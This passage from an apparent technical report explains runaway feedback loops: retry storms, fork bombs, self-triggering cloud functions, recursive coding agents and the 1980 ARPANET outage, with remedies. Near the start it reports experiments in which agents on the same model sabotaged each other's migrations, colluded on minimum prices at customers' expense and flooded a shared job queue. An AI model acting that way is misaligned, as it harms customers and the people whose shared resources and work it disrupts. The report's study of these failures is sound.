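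Because every episode began with a conflict, the objection rules out conclusions about how often conflicts arise, but not about how agents respond to them. The researchers asked for a migration, not for sabotage, and the agents chose how to respond. All the models faced the same task, so the set-up cannot explain why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and Opus 4.6 seldom did.

In other ways, the set-up may have made matters worse than they would be in practice. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, noted in the same article that a human developer would message a colleague. Real agents could have a shared channel from the start, and narrower permissions would prevent some of the sabotage. The three agents in each episode also ran on the same model, so if one was inclined to escalate, the other two were as well. Anthropic saw copies of a model make the same mistake together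 in other tests, including one in which agents flooded a shared job queue. A group running on different models might have settled sooner, as the mixed pair did in the scheduling tests by Chugh and colleagues, but it might also have settled less peacefully.

### Fixed rules and agents that can negotiate

The programs that priced the fly book had no way to leave their loop, because neither rule depended on how long the exchange had lasted or how absurd the price had become. They could have continued until a person intervened or the website rejected the price. The Claude agents could notice that they were in a conflict, work out the cause and agree to stop. A keyword bot or a Wikipedia bot cannot do this unless its developer has built in that ability.

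The same flexibility let the agents make things worse. Bordeebook's program could raise a price but could not disable profnath's account. Fixed rules are also easier to check in advance. Anyone who knows the two pricing factors can multiply them to tell whether the price will keep rising, but no such formula exists for two agents. Their owner can only run many trials and count the outcomes, and the results may change with the next model.

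Anthropic also tested agents as sellers, in a setting much closer to Amazon's. Between three and eight agents played a pricing game in which they all paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The agents avoided both a runaway price and a price war, but at their customers' expense. Two fixed rules that copied each other's price would also have kept it steady, at whatever level it started.

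## Retries that keep an overloaded service down

Programs that retry failed requests can form a loop because they all depend on the same server, even if they don't react to each other's actions as pricing programs and Wikipedia bots do. Their requests lengthen the server's queue, a longer queue makes more requests fail, and the programs send the failed requests again.

### How a slow answer leads to more requests

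A program that sends a request over a network can't distinguish a late answer from one that will never come. Its developer therefore sets a timeout, the longest the program will wait, and usually has it send the request again when the time runs out. Retrying helps if the network lost the first request, but it adds to the server's work if the server is slow.

Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests a second and 2,500 are waiting. An app on someone's phone has a timeout of two seconds.

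1. The app's request joins the end of the queue.
2. Two seconds later, the app gives up and sends a second copy, which also joins the end of the queue.
3. Half a second after that, the server reaches the first copy, does the work and sends an answer. The app is no longer waiting for it.
4. The second copy is still in the queue. The server will do the same work again, and if the queue is no shorter, that answer will be late too.

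If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the app makes at most k attempts, the expected number of attempts is

1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1) = (1 − p^k)/(1 − p).

If a client tries each request up to three times, it makes an average of 1.11 attempts per request when a tenth of attempts fail, 1.75 when half fail, and 3 when all fail.

Large services consist of layers that call each other, and each layer may have its own retry rule. Suppose an app calls a gateway, which calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls a database. If the database is down and each of the four callers makes three attempts, one tap in the app sends the database 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 requests.

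Requests multiply far less when only some of them fail. If only the database fails, the four layers behave like one caller that makes up to 81 attempts and stops at the first success. The formula then gives an average of 2 requests if half of them fail, 10 if 90% fail and about 56 if 99% fail. Retries therefore add more load as each one becomes less likely to succeed.

Retries can do harm even when they add little traffic. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, simulated a chain of five services, each running at half its capacity. When 60% of requests failed at three of the services, allowing up to three retries per call reduced the share of successful requests from 55.4% to 41.5%. The retries increased peak traffic by only 34%, whereas a formula that multiplies the increases at each layer had predicted a tenfold rise. Traffic rose less than predicted mainly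 because the simulated queues rejected requests once they were full, but the retries still took places in those queues that new requests could have used.

### Why the overload outlasts its cause

Suppose users send the server in the example 800 requests a second, and every client retries once. The server has spare capacity, so its queue is normally almost empty. Then a surge brings 1,500 requests a second for five seconds. The queue grows by 500 a second to 2,500, so a new request waits two and a half seconds, longer than the timeout.

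When the surge ends, users again send 800 requests a second, but each of these now times out and leads to a retry, which doubles the load to 1,600 a second. In this state, called a metastable failure, the server still completes requests at its full rate of 1,000 a second, but the queue grows by 600 a second and no answer arrives in time.

The server can recover only if its load falls below 1,000 requests a second. Each user request produces two requests to the server, so user demand must fall below 500 a second. If it falls to 450, the load is 900 and the queue shrinks by 100 a second. A queue of 10,000 takes 80 seconds to shrink to 2,000. At that length, answers arrive in time again and retries stop. After the rest of the queue has cleared, users can safely return to 800 requests a second.

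At any demand between 500 and 1,000 requests a second, the server may work perfectly or not at all, depending on what happened earlier. With up to three attempts per request, the lower limit would be 333. If clients never stop retrying, no level of demand is safe. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that a service cannot get stuck if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the work. They add that operators knowingly run their systems above this limit because staying below it would leave much of the equipment idle.

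Unlike a loop between two autoresponders, this one needs new requests from users to continue. No client in the example retries more than once, but the overload persists because old requests delay new ones, which then time out and are retried. If users stopped sending requests, the server would work through its queue and the loop would end.

Recovery is guaranteed below the limit of 500, but a service may also recover at higher demand. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues simulated an example in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). Their server handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5, and clients wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. Ten minutes after a surge of 20 requests a second, the server was still stuck. It recovered quickly when demand was reduced to 8 a second, although recovery is guaranteed only below 2.5. The queue held about 100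 requests, slightly more than the 90 it could handle within the timeout, so some answers were probably still arriving in time. Without retries, the queue always empties eventually if demand is below capacity.

### How common these failures are

The best-known early case is the congestion collapse of 1986, when traffic on parts of the internet slowed almost to a standstill. Computers sent packets again when no acknowledgement came in time, even though many of the originals were still waiting in a queue, so duplicates took up much of the network's capacity. Van Jacobson investigated the collapse and helped change TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, so that a sender slows down when packets go missing.

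Engineers later met the same pattern in data centres and called it a retry storm, a death spiral or a cascading failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) brought these cases into one framework. Drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, the paper reports that such failures have caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies. They can happen without a hardware fault, configuration error or software bug, and the cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and others had long known about such problems.

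Bronson and colleagues gave simplified examples from Facebook but no incident data. To find some, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases come from 11 organisations. Huang and colleagues say the outages lasted 1.5 to 73.5 hours, though their own list also includes one of about 10 minutes and one of about 70 minutes. The most common length was between 4 and 10 hours.

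Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Huang and colleagues name 11 such cases, and their list also marks a December 2021 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) as sustained by retries. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and surges in demand contributed to about 35% of incidents. In more than half of the cases, operators had to reduce the load to recover.

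These shares describe outages serious enough for a public report. Many reports were vague, so Huang and colleagues had to judge whether an overload had sustained itself. Their count for AWS is a better measure of how much such failures matter. Self-sustaining overloads caused at least 4 of its 15 major outages in a decade.

Other loops can keep a service down without retries. At Twitter, a long queue used more memory, so the program spent more time clearing memory and processed jobs more slowly, which made the queue longer. Losing a cache, which stores copies of frequent answers, can also start a loop. If the cache answers 90% of requests, a database that handles 300 requests a second is enough for a service that receives 3,000. Without the cache, all 3,000 reach the database and time out, so there are no answers to refill the cache.

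In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. They argue that the common feature of metastable failures is a feedback loop, rather than overload, in which each component's corrective action disrupts another component. For example, retrying a failed request is sensible for the client but adds load to a server that is already overloaded.

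### Two outages in 2025

On 12 September 2025, the dashboard where customers of the internet company Cloudflare change their settings was unavailable or unreliable for 75 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traced the problem to a bug in the dashboard and an update to the service that checks whether a request is authorised. The bug made browsers call that service many times while displaying a page, instead of once.

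The self-sustaining loop began when engineers restarted the service. Every open dashboard tried to log in again at once, which overloaded the service and disrupted the dashboards again. Engineers call such a rush a thundering herd. Adding computing resources restored most of Cloudflare's other functions but not the dashboard, and an attempted repair made the problem worse. The dashboard recovered after engineers limited the rate of requests and undid the repair.

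The effects of the bug and the loop are hard to separate in this case. The faulty dashboard had been in use for 85 minutes before the outage began, so the bug alone did not bring the service down. But Cloudflare fixed the bug only after the outage was over, so the case does not show that the logins could have kept the service down without it. Engineers had trouble separating the two at the time because they could not tell retries from new requests. Cloudflare has since begun to label retries and planned to add random delays to those from the dashboard.

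In the AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025, the fault is easier to distinguish from the loop. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the program that publishes network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One copy of the program fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated lists, then deleted the list in use. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB had no address, so nothing could connect to it. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

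The loop was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program there holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases expired during the fault.

1. When DynamoDB returned, the program began to renew the leases of a very large number of servers.
2. The work took so long that leases timed out before the program had finished setting them up.
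3. Each timeout put another attempt in the queue, which made the remaining work slower still.

AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Customers still could not start new virtual machines after the original fault was fixed. The engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied their queues. All leases were in place by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault was fixed.

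This loop came closer to sustaining itself than the one in the worked example, because each server without a lease had to keep trying until it got one, whether or not customers sent requests.

The system that sends network settings to new virtual machines was working through a backlog until 10:36 a.m. The backlog was not a loop, but it set off feedback in another service, which distributes traffic among machines. New machines without settings alternately passed and failed their health checks, so the service kept removing them and putting them back. This increased the load on the checking system and delayed its checks, which led the service to remove more capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., while settings were still arriving late, so it is unclear whether the alternation would have continued if they had arrived on time.

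DynamoDB had also failed for about four and a half hours in September 2015, as AWS describes in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. Huang and colleagues include this incident among the failures that retries sustained.

### Agents that make the same choice

A conventional client retries by a rule its developer chose, but a language-model agent may decide for itself when to retry. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same decision.

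In one experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly wrote scripts that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. At that rate, 22 scripts could send about 2.4 million requests in an hour. Anthropic does not report how many agents took part or how long the run lasted.

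A script could request the same job thousands of times, so the low share of accepted requests does not show how many jobs went undone. Each script sent requests on a timer and would have continued whatever the others did, so the requests were not strictly retries and the scripts did not form a self-sustaining loop. There may have been feedback between the agents, since each had more reason to make frequent requests if the others were crowding the queue. As in the experiment with three incompatible migrations, the agents competed through scripts.

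Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how similar the agents are. When 30 agents on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, all the agents settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and some will run on models other than Claude. It still expects them to vary less than people would.

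If copies of a model also choose the same waiting time after a failure, their retries will arrive together, as the logins from Cloudflare's dashboards did. The experiments did not test this directly. A simple precaution is to set the delay with a random-number generator instead of letting the model choose it.

The wording of a message can also affect how an agent retries. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave agents simulated programming tasks in which a tool call timed out. To retry safely, an agent should reuse the idempotency key, a code that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when a second key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the second key was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the correct key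 every time. The study did not measure load, but a server cannot easily discard a retry with a new key as a duplicate, because it looks like a new job.

### Slowing or refusing retries

With backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt, typically twice as long as before. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that this eliminated the failure in their model, in which a server could handle 35 requests per step and received 30, and clients never gave up. Each unanswered request adds retries at a constant rate when the interval is fixed, but more and more slowly when the interval grows.

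Backoff helps much less if clients already limit their attempts. In the worked example, 800 requests a second lead to 800 retries a second whether each retry comes after two seconds or after a minute. The longer delay gives the server some time to clear its queue, but if the queue is too long to clear in that time, the load returns to 1,600 requests a second.

Random delays also keep clients from all retrying at the same moment. If 10,000 clients lose their connection together and all retry after exactly one second, the server receives 10,000 requests almost at once. If random delays spread the retries over 20 seconds, it receives about 500 a second. The advice to randomise delays is decades old, yet when Mehan and Saluja searched 200 open-source Python projects, only 1 of the 113 retry settings they found in production code had a random delay, and 31% had no delay at all. The search missed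 many projects with retries, and Python may not be typical.

A retry budget limits retries to a share of first attempts. With a budget of 10%, the server in the example receives at most 880 requests a second and recovers even if demand doesn't fall. Budgets are less reliable when each layer has its own. If four layers in a row each add 10%, the last one receives 46% more requests, or 1,171 a second, which is too many for it to recover. In Mehan and Saluja's simulations, an adjustable budget did much better than ordinary retries but slightly worse than no retries. In the hardest case, 54.9% of requests succeeded with the budget and 55.4% with no retries. This suggests that a budget mainly limits the damage when failures persist.

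A circuit breaker temporarily stops all calls to a service after too many have failed. In Mehan and Saluja's simulation, a breaker that stopped calls for 30 seconds after half had failed kept extra traffic to 3% or less. But a breaker that trips at that point also blocks the half of calls that would have succeeded. If many breakers trip together, they may also allow calls again together and send the service a new rush of requests.

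These methods all depend on the clients, but with load shedding the server itself refuses requests that it cannot answer in time. The simplest way to do this is to limit the length of the queue. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handled 10 requests a second, with a timeout of five seconds. After a ten-minute surge, the server stayed overloaded if the queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered if the limit was 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every answer comes too late, whereas a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, which is within the timeout.

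Load shedding turns some users away, and their clients may retry the refused requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend serving first attempts before retries, which they consider better than backoff because it adds no delay. In the worked example, this would give all 800 new requests an answer in time and leave capacity for 200 old ones. But the server has to be able to distinguish retries from first attempts, and Cloudflare's could not.

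### A test on a language-model server

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared several of these methods on vLLM, a program that runs language models to answer requests. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and made up to four attempts. If every attempt fails, the normal load becomes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity.

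Without retries, the server recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge, but when clients retried, they received no answer to any call made in the 12 minutes after it. After a smaller surge of 1.5 times capacity, the server recovered despite the retries, because the backlog took only about 54 seconds to clear and most answers could still arrive in time.

Cancelling a request when its client gives up stops the server from working on it, but this did not restore service in any run with retries. By the time the server began to process a retry, the client was typically less than half a second from giving up again. When the client gave up, the server dropped the work, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of the computation on prompts went to requests that the server later cancelled.

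The table shows how other methods performed on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of calls made during the surge that eventually succeeded.

| Method | Service recovered within 12 minutes | Surge calls answered |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without any control | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget of 10% | Yes | 51–54% |
| Limit of 100 requests in the server | Yes | 41% |
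| Limit of 100 in front of the server, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
| Joining each retry to the request already in progress | Yes | 100% |

The budget and the limit in the server restored service for later callers but did little or nothing for those caught in the surge. Coalescing, which joins retries to existing work, answered every caller, though nearly half of the surge calls took longer than two minutes. It avoids the wasted work in step 3 of the first example because the client's second attempt receives the answer to its first.

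Coalescing, which joins a retry to the original request, failed when Zhang and Wang combined it with immediate cancellation. The server had already dropped the original request by the time the retry arrived. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds solved this because clients retried within three.

The tests used artificial requests, one type of processor and one retry rule, so other servers may need different settings. Coalescing also requires every attempt at a request to carry the same identifier and reach the same machine. Zhang and Wang checked one version of OpenAI's Python toolkit and found that it numbered its retries but did not add such an identifier, so a developer would have to supply one.

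## Programs that launch further copies or runs of themselves

A program that keeps starting new copies of itself can overload a computer without any outside requests. A similar problem occurs in cloud services when a function's output triggers another run of the same function, and in coding agents that can start further agents.

### How one process becomes thousands

A process is a running program. On Unix systems such as Linux, a process creates another with an operation called fork. The operating system gives the new process a number, adds it to a table and lets it continue from the same point in the same program as the original. A second operation, exec, loads a different program into an existing process, so it adds nothing to the table.

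A fork bomb is a program that does nothing except start more copies of itself. The best-known one is a 13-character line for the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. It defines a function that calls itself twice and runs both calls in the background, so the shell does not wait for them to finish.

If each copy starts two more and then ends, R is 2 and there are 2ⁿ processes after n rounds. Linux traditionally allows 32,768 (2¹⁵) processes, so the copies reach the limit after about 15 rounds, or about 0.15 seconds if each round takes a hundredth of a second. Many newer systems allow about four million processes, which adds only seven rounds.

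In practice, memory or processor time may run out first. Launchpad's *ubuntu freezes completely (all graphics and mouse) when executing shell ascii forkbomb*, a bug report about a 2007 version of Ubuntu Linux, describes low-resource warnings in less than a second and a mouse pointer that stopped moving within a few seconds. The person who filed the report also tried the command on a hosting company's server shared with other customers, and it went down.

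### Deliberate and accidental fork bombs

People who write fork bombs normally intend them to copy themselves, so most fork bombs, like worms, fall outside the subject of this report. *The (fork) Bombing of Redbrick* (wizzdom, 2024) describes one such case, in which someone ran the 13-character version on the login servers of a student computing society in Dublin. But the person who runs a fork bomb may not know what it is. In *How I accidentally ran a fork bomb and crashed my laptop*, moonlitpath describes running one after asking ChatGPT for a script that would put some load on the processor.

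A programmer can write a fork bomb by accident. David (2016), in *self-reproducing programs*, a thread on a Unix history mailing list, recalls writing a long shell script at the University of California, San Diego. He gave one of its functions the same name as the script, so the line that should have called the function started another copy of the script instead. David had logged out for the night, and by the next day the server's load had reached several hundred.

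Another accident began as a prank at a small internet provider, where a support employee and an engineer kept logging each other off. The employee recalls on Red Hat's website writing a script that ended the engineer's session and then ran a copy of itself. About five minutes later the system couldn't start any more processes, and he had to restart a whole cluster of servers.

His script started only one copy per run, so R was 1, but each run presumably stayed in the process table while it waited for its copy to finish. The number of processes would then grow by one per round instead of doubling, and a table with 32,768 places would fill after about 32,768 rounds. If the script had used exec, each copy would have replaced the previous one, and the loop would still have run for ever, but with a single process.

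A startup file can create the same kind of chain. The shell bash reads a file called .bashrc when it starts. If that file contains a command to start bash, the new shell may read the file and start another. Red Hat's *bashrc stuck in loop for unclear reason* describes a customer whose .bashrc kept looping, apparently because of a bash command in it.

The number of processes can also grow much faster than by doubling. According to *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, Claude Code used a program called pgrep to list the processes it had started, but a faulty version of pgrep listed every process on the computer. The article suggests that Claude Code then ran pgrep again for each process on the list. If so, a computer with 300 processes would soon have 300 more, each producing another full list, and R would be in the hundreds. Replacing the faulty version seemed to solve the problem. PM2,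 a program for managing server processes, had run into the same fault earlier.

### Killing the copies and limiting their number

Once the table is full, new forks fail, but the existing copies keep trying to fork. If an administrator kills one copy, another forks and fills the free place almost immediately. The administrator may not even be able to list the copies, because the program that lists processes also needs a place in the table.

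A single process can be just as hard to kill if its process ID keeps changing. Tony Finch, replying to David, describes a server program that restarted itself continuously because of a mistake in its restart logic. Each process started a new one and exited, so only one ran at a time, but the ID changed hundreds of times per second. Finch aimed a kill command at an ID slightly ahead of the current one and repeated it as fast as he could, but he kept missing. He stopped the program by running between five and ten copies of a small program that sent kill commands, each aimed at a neighbouring ID.

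Another participant asked whether Finch could have suspended every process first. Suspending them first is a common remedy for fork bombs, because a suspended copy keeps its place in the process table but cannot start another copy. The administrator can then kill the suspended copies without new ones appearing.

Setting a limit in advance is easier. Linux can limit the number of processes per user account. KernelTalks, a website for system administrators, explains that a fork bomb then produces a stream of error messages, but the system stays usable if the limit is low enough. The limit stops the loop from growing while there is still capacity for other users, but it does not end the loop. The user can interrupt the bomb, or an administrator can kill it from another session.

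A limit per account does not help much if several services share one account, and it normally does not apply to the administrator's account, which Finch's program was using. Linux therefore also has control groups, each of which can have its own limit on the number of processes. A new process joins the group of the process that started it, so forked copies count toward the same limit. Such a limit would not have stopped Finch's program, which never had more than one process, but recent versions of Linux can also kill every process in a group at once.

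### Cloud functions that trigger themselves

A cloud function is code that a provider runs whenever a chosen event occurs. Amazon's service for this is Lambda. Suppose a customer wants a smaller version of every photo that users upload.

1. A user uploads a photo to a storage area, which triggers the function.
2. The function makes a smaller version and saves it in the same storage area.
3. The new file triggers the function again, which makes a smaller version of the smaller version.

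Each run of the function triggers one more, so R is 1. If the function saves two sizes of each photo, R is 2. Lambda adds computing capacity as the number of runs rises, so the loop does not quickly fill a process table as a fork bomb does. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* warns that a loop can use up all the capacity available to an account and cause unexpected charges. A common mistake is to give the function's source and destination settings the same value.

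In July 2023, AWS introduced automatic detection of such loops, at first only for loops through two of its messaging services (AWS, 2023). It later extended detection to the storage service in the example (AWS, 2024) and to all its commercial regions (AWS, 2026). Each event carries a count of how often it has led to a run of the function. When the function sends something on, AWS's programming library passes along the updated count. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run.

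This is much like the hop limit on a packet, except that the count carries over into new messages. Detection fails if a function uses an old version of the library or if the loop passes through a service it does not cover, such as the database DynamoDB.

The threshold limits the length of a chain, but not necessarily the total number of runs. If the function saves two files per run and each carries its own count, as AWS's description implies, the runs total

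1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535

before Lambda has blocked every branch. With three files per run, the total is about 21.5 million. AWS's warning email can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, so a customer would do well to follow its advice and set a billing alarm too.

Some loops are intentional. A function might fetch a long list one page at a time and send itself a message with the number of the next page. Lambda's loop detection would stop it after about 16 pages, so AWS lets customers turn the detection off for individual functions.

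GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has a stricter rule for workflows, which are scripts that run automatically after events such as a change to the code. A workflow that raises a program's version number after every change could trigger itself forever, because raising the number is itself a change. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with its own access token, GITHUB_TOKEN, don't start a new workflow run, which reduces R to zero for those events.

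There are two exceptions. Explicit requests to start a workflow always work. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed code change), GitHub prepares a new run but waits for a person to approve it.

Lambda allows about 16 rounds, whereas GitHub blocks the first repetition. GitHub's rule also blocks harmless chains, such as a workflow that tests the changes made by another. Developers who want such a chain can use a personal access token, but this also removes the protection against accidental loops.

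### Coding agents that start more agents

Claude Code can automatically run commands, called hooks, at certain points, such as when a session starts or after the agent uses a tool. A hook that starts Claude Code again can create a fork bomb, because the new session may run the same hook and start another.

In 2026, a developer's Claude Code hook started two more sessions in the background whenever a session began, according to *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, a summary of the developer's blog post. The developer left the computer at 2 a.m. and came back at 11 a.m. to find hundreds of sessions running and the mouse and keyboard unresponsive. After a forced restart, the developer found that the bill for model use had risen by about $600.

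Even if each doubling took a minute, the loop would have reached 256 sessions in eight minutes and 512 in nine, so it had probably stopped growing long before morning. Each session needed a lot of memory, and the computer ran out before the charges rose further. On a service that adds machines automatically, the same hook could have cost much more.

Hooks that run after a tool call carry the same risk. A lesson from egghead, a site with programming courses, shows that agents launched from a project inherit its settings, including its hooks. If one of those hooks calls Claude, it can launch new agents endlessly. The lesson prevents this by starting the new agents with a separate settings file that turns off all hooks.

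An agent can also start sub-agents, which each handle part of its task and report back. *Sub-agent calls parent agent in a recursion bomb* (2026) describes a code-review agent whose sub-agents could start sub-agents of their own. Their instructions were to do so "if needed", and they always judged it necessary. The account reports 4,096 running at once by the twelfth level, which is exactly 2¹², as if every sub-agent had started exactly two more. It names no author or company, so it is better read as an illustration than as evidence.

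By default, Anthropic's Claude Code limits sub-agents to three levels below the main conversation and 20 running at once. An agent at the third level normally lacks the tool for starting others, so it must do the work itself. If every agent above that level starts five sub-agents, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 in total. But there is no limit on the total over a session, so the main agent could keep starting new ones as earlier ones finish.

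These limits would probably not have stopped the $600 loop. They apply to sub-agents that Claude starts with a particular tool, but the hook started new sessions of Claude Code as ordinary programs. The operating system's limit on processes would have capped the number of sessions if the developer had set it low enough.

Another option is to send every automatic launch through one queue. Trailor, a developer who has Claude agents investigate alerts from his systems, used to start an agent for every alert. He replaced this with a queue that holds at most 20 tasks and ends each task after 30 minutes. If an agent's work sets off another alert, the queue limits how many agents can follow, as long as nothing starts an agent outside it.

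### Infinite agentic loops

An agent can also run endlessly without starting new agents. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tools, agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. The path must lead to actions that cost money or add to the text or data the agent carries forward. "Infinite" refers to the missing limit, so the definition covers even a program that has always stopped so far.

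The paper's main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project for building applications with language models. Part of its code handles requests to Moonshot AI's models.

1. The program sends the conversation so far to the model.
2. The model replies and gives a reason for ending its reply. The reason "tool_calls" means that it wants to use a tool.
3. If the tool is a web search, the program adds the model's request and a tool message to the conversation.
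4. As long as the reason is "tool_calls", the program returns to step 1 with the longer conversation.

The loop ends when the model gives another reason, but the program doesn't limit the number of rounds or the running time. The code's "break" command ends only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools. If the first tool the model asks for is not a web search, the program sends the same conversation again with nothing added, and the model may well repeat its request.

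Costs rise faster than the number of rounds because the model rereads the whole conversation each time. If the conversation starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per round, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 rounds.

### How the scanner checks for a limit

Hou and colleagues built a scanner that searches for such loops without running the agent. The scanner has to check that a limit in the code applies to the whole loop. For example, if a writing agent is limited to ten turns per draft but an evaluator can reject any number of drafts, the loop can continue indefinitely.

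1. The scanner translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored data and limits. It understands eight common toolkits for building agents, whose settings can create loops that are not visible as loops in the code.
2. It draws a graph of which step can lead to which and looks for closed paths.
3. It keeps the paths that an agent can reach and that include costly calls or growing data.
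4. For each path, it determines what decides whether to continue, such as a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
5. It checks whether a limit applies to the whole repeated path. A condition that depends on the model's output, like the one in bisheng, does not count.

The scanner found 340 possible loops in 6,549 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, discarded all but 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each of these and confirmed the 68 loops mentioned earlier.

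| What can keep the path going | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| The model asking for more tools | 16 |
| Agents answering each other in a chat | 14 |
| A workflow step leading back to an earlier one | 9 |
| Messages re-entering the program | 7 |
| An agent, a delegated task or an evaluator starting another round | 5 |

An assistant published by NVIDIA can get stuck in a loop while trying to fix an empty answer. If the model returns one, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

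Of the scanner's 74 reports, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops with limits that were hard to recognise, such as a default of three rounds in one of the toolkits. The result also depends somewhat on the filtering by GPT-5.5. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis, the later runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

The number of loops the scanner missed is much less certain. To look for them, Hou and colleagues used two other methods based on language models to search 264 of the projects. These methods produced 239 further warnings, seven of which identified real loops. But these were the projects in which the scanner had already found a possible loop, so the comparison could not show what it missed in the other 6,285. Even within the 264, one method ran out of time or failed in 75 projects, and the other read fewer than half of the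 files.

### Code that could loop and agents that did

A loop without a limit can still have an R below 1. In bisheng, R is the chance that a model reply includes another tool call. If that chance is always 90%, the program calls the model ten times on average. The program runs out of control only if the chance stays very close to 100%, for example because the model keeps receiving the same input. Hou and colleagues did not measure this chance for any of the 68 loops.

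Users have reported runaway agents. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, one user describes an agent that got stuck searching and used more than 100 million tokens before the user stopped it manually. The user says Cursor's support team refused to give any credit for the wasted tokens. The cause is unclear from the post, but a fixed token limit for each task would have stopped the agent regardless.

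## Faulty messages that networks kept copying

Networks copy messages automatically because a node (a computer that passes on traffic) has to tell all the others when, for example, a line breaks. The copying normally ends once every node has the message. In a few well-documented failures, it continued for hours and stopped ordinary traffic.

### The ARPANET failure of 1980

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, was unusable for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of network control protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains the outage. Rosen worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that ran the network.

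Each node regularly sent out a routing update listing its working lines to neighbouring nodes and the delay on each.

1. The node that wrote an update gave it a sequence number and sent a copy to each neighbour.
2. A neighbour compared this number with that of the last update it had accepted from the same node. If the new update counted as later, the neighbour stored it and sent copies to all its own neighbours, including the one it came from. Otherwise it discarded the update.
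3. The copy that came back served as a receipt. If none arrived within about a tenth of a second, the sender rebuilt the update from its stored tables and sent it again.

Sequence numbers had six bits, so they ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. A node could not simply treat the larger number as the later one, since 0 comes after 63. Instead, update n counted as later than update m if

n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32.

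On a clock face with 64 hours, n counts as later than m if it is less than half a turn ahead. If the two are exactly half a turn apart, the larger number counts as later.

The rule works if a node never has to compare two updates from the same source with numbers far apart, and this seemed safe to assume. A node could create at most 12 updates a minute, so it needed at least two minutes and 40 seconds to get from 8 to 40. Updates normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second, so number 8 should have stopped circulating long before then.

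During the failure, engineers saved the memory of several nodes and found it full of routing updates waiting for processing. All of them had originated at node 50, which by then was out of service and sending nothing. Their numbers repeated in the order 8, 40, 44.

| Number the node holds | Number that arrives | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 40 is larger by 32 | The node accepts 40 and copies it to its neighbours |
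| 40 | 44 | 44 is larger by 4 | The node accepts 44 and copies it to its neighbours |
| 44 | 8 | 8 is smaller by 36 | The node accepts 8 and copies it to its neighbours |

After the third row, the node is back where it started and will accept 40 again. No update could become the latest, so the copying never ended. The nodes were soon processing updates as fast as they could, which kept R at about 1.

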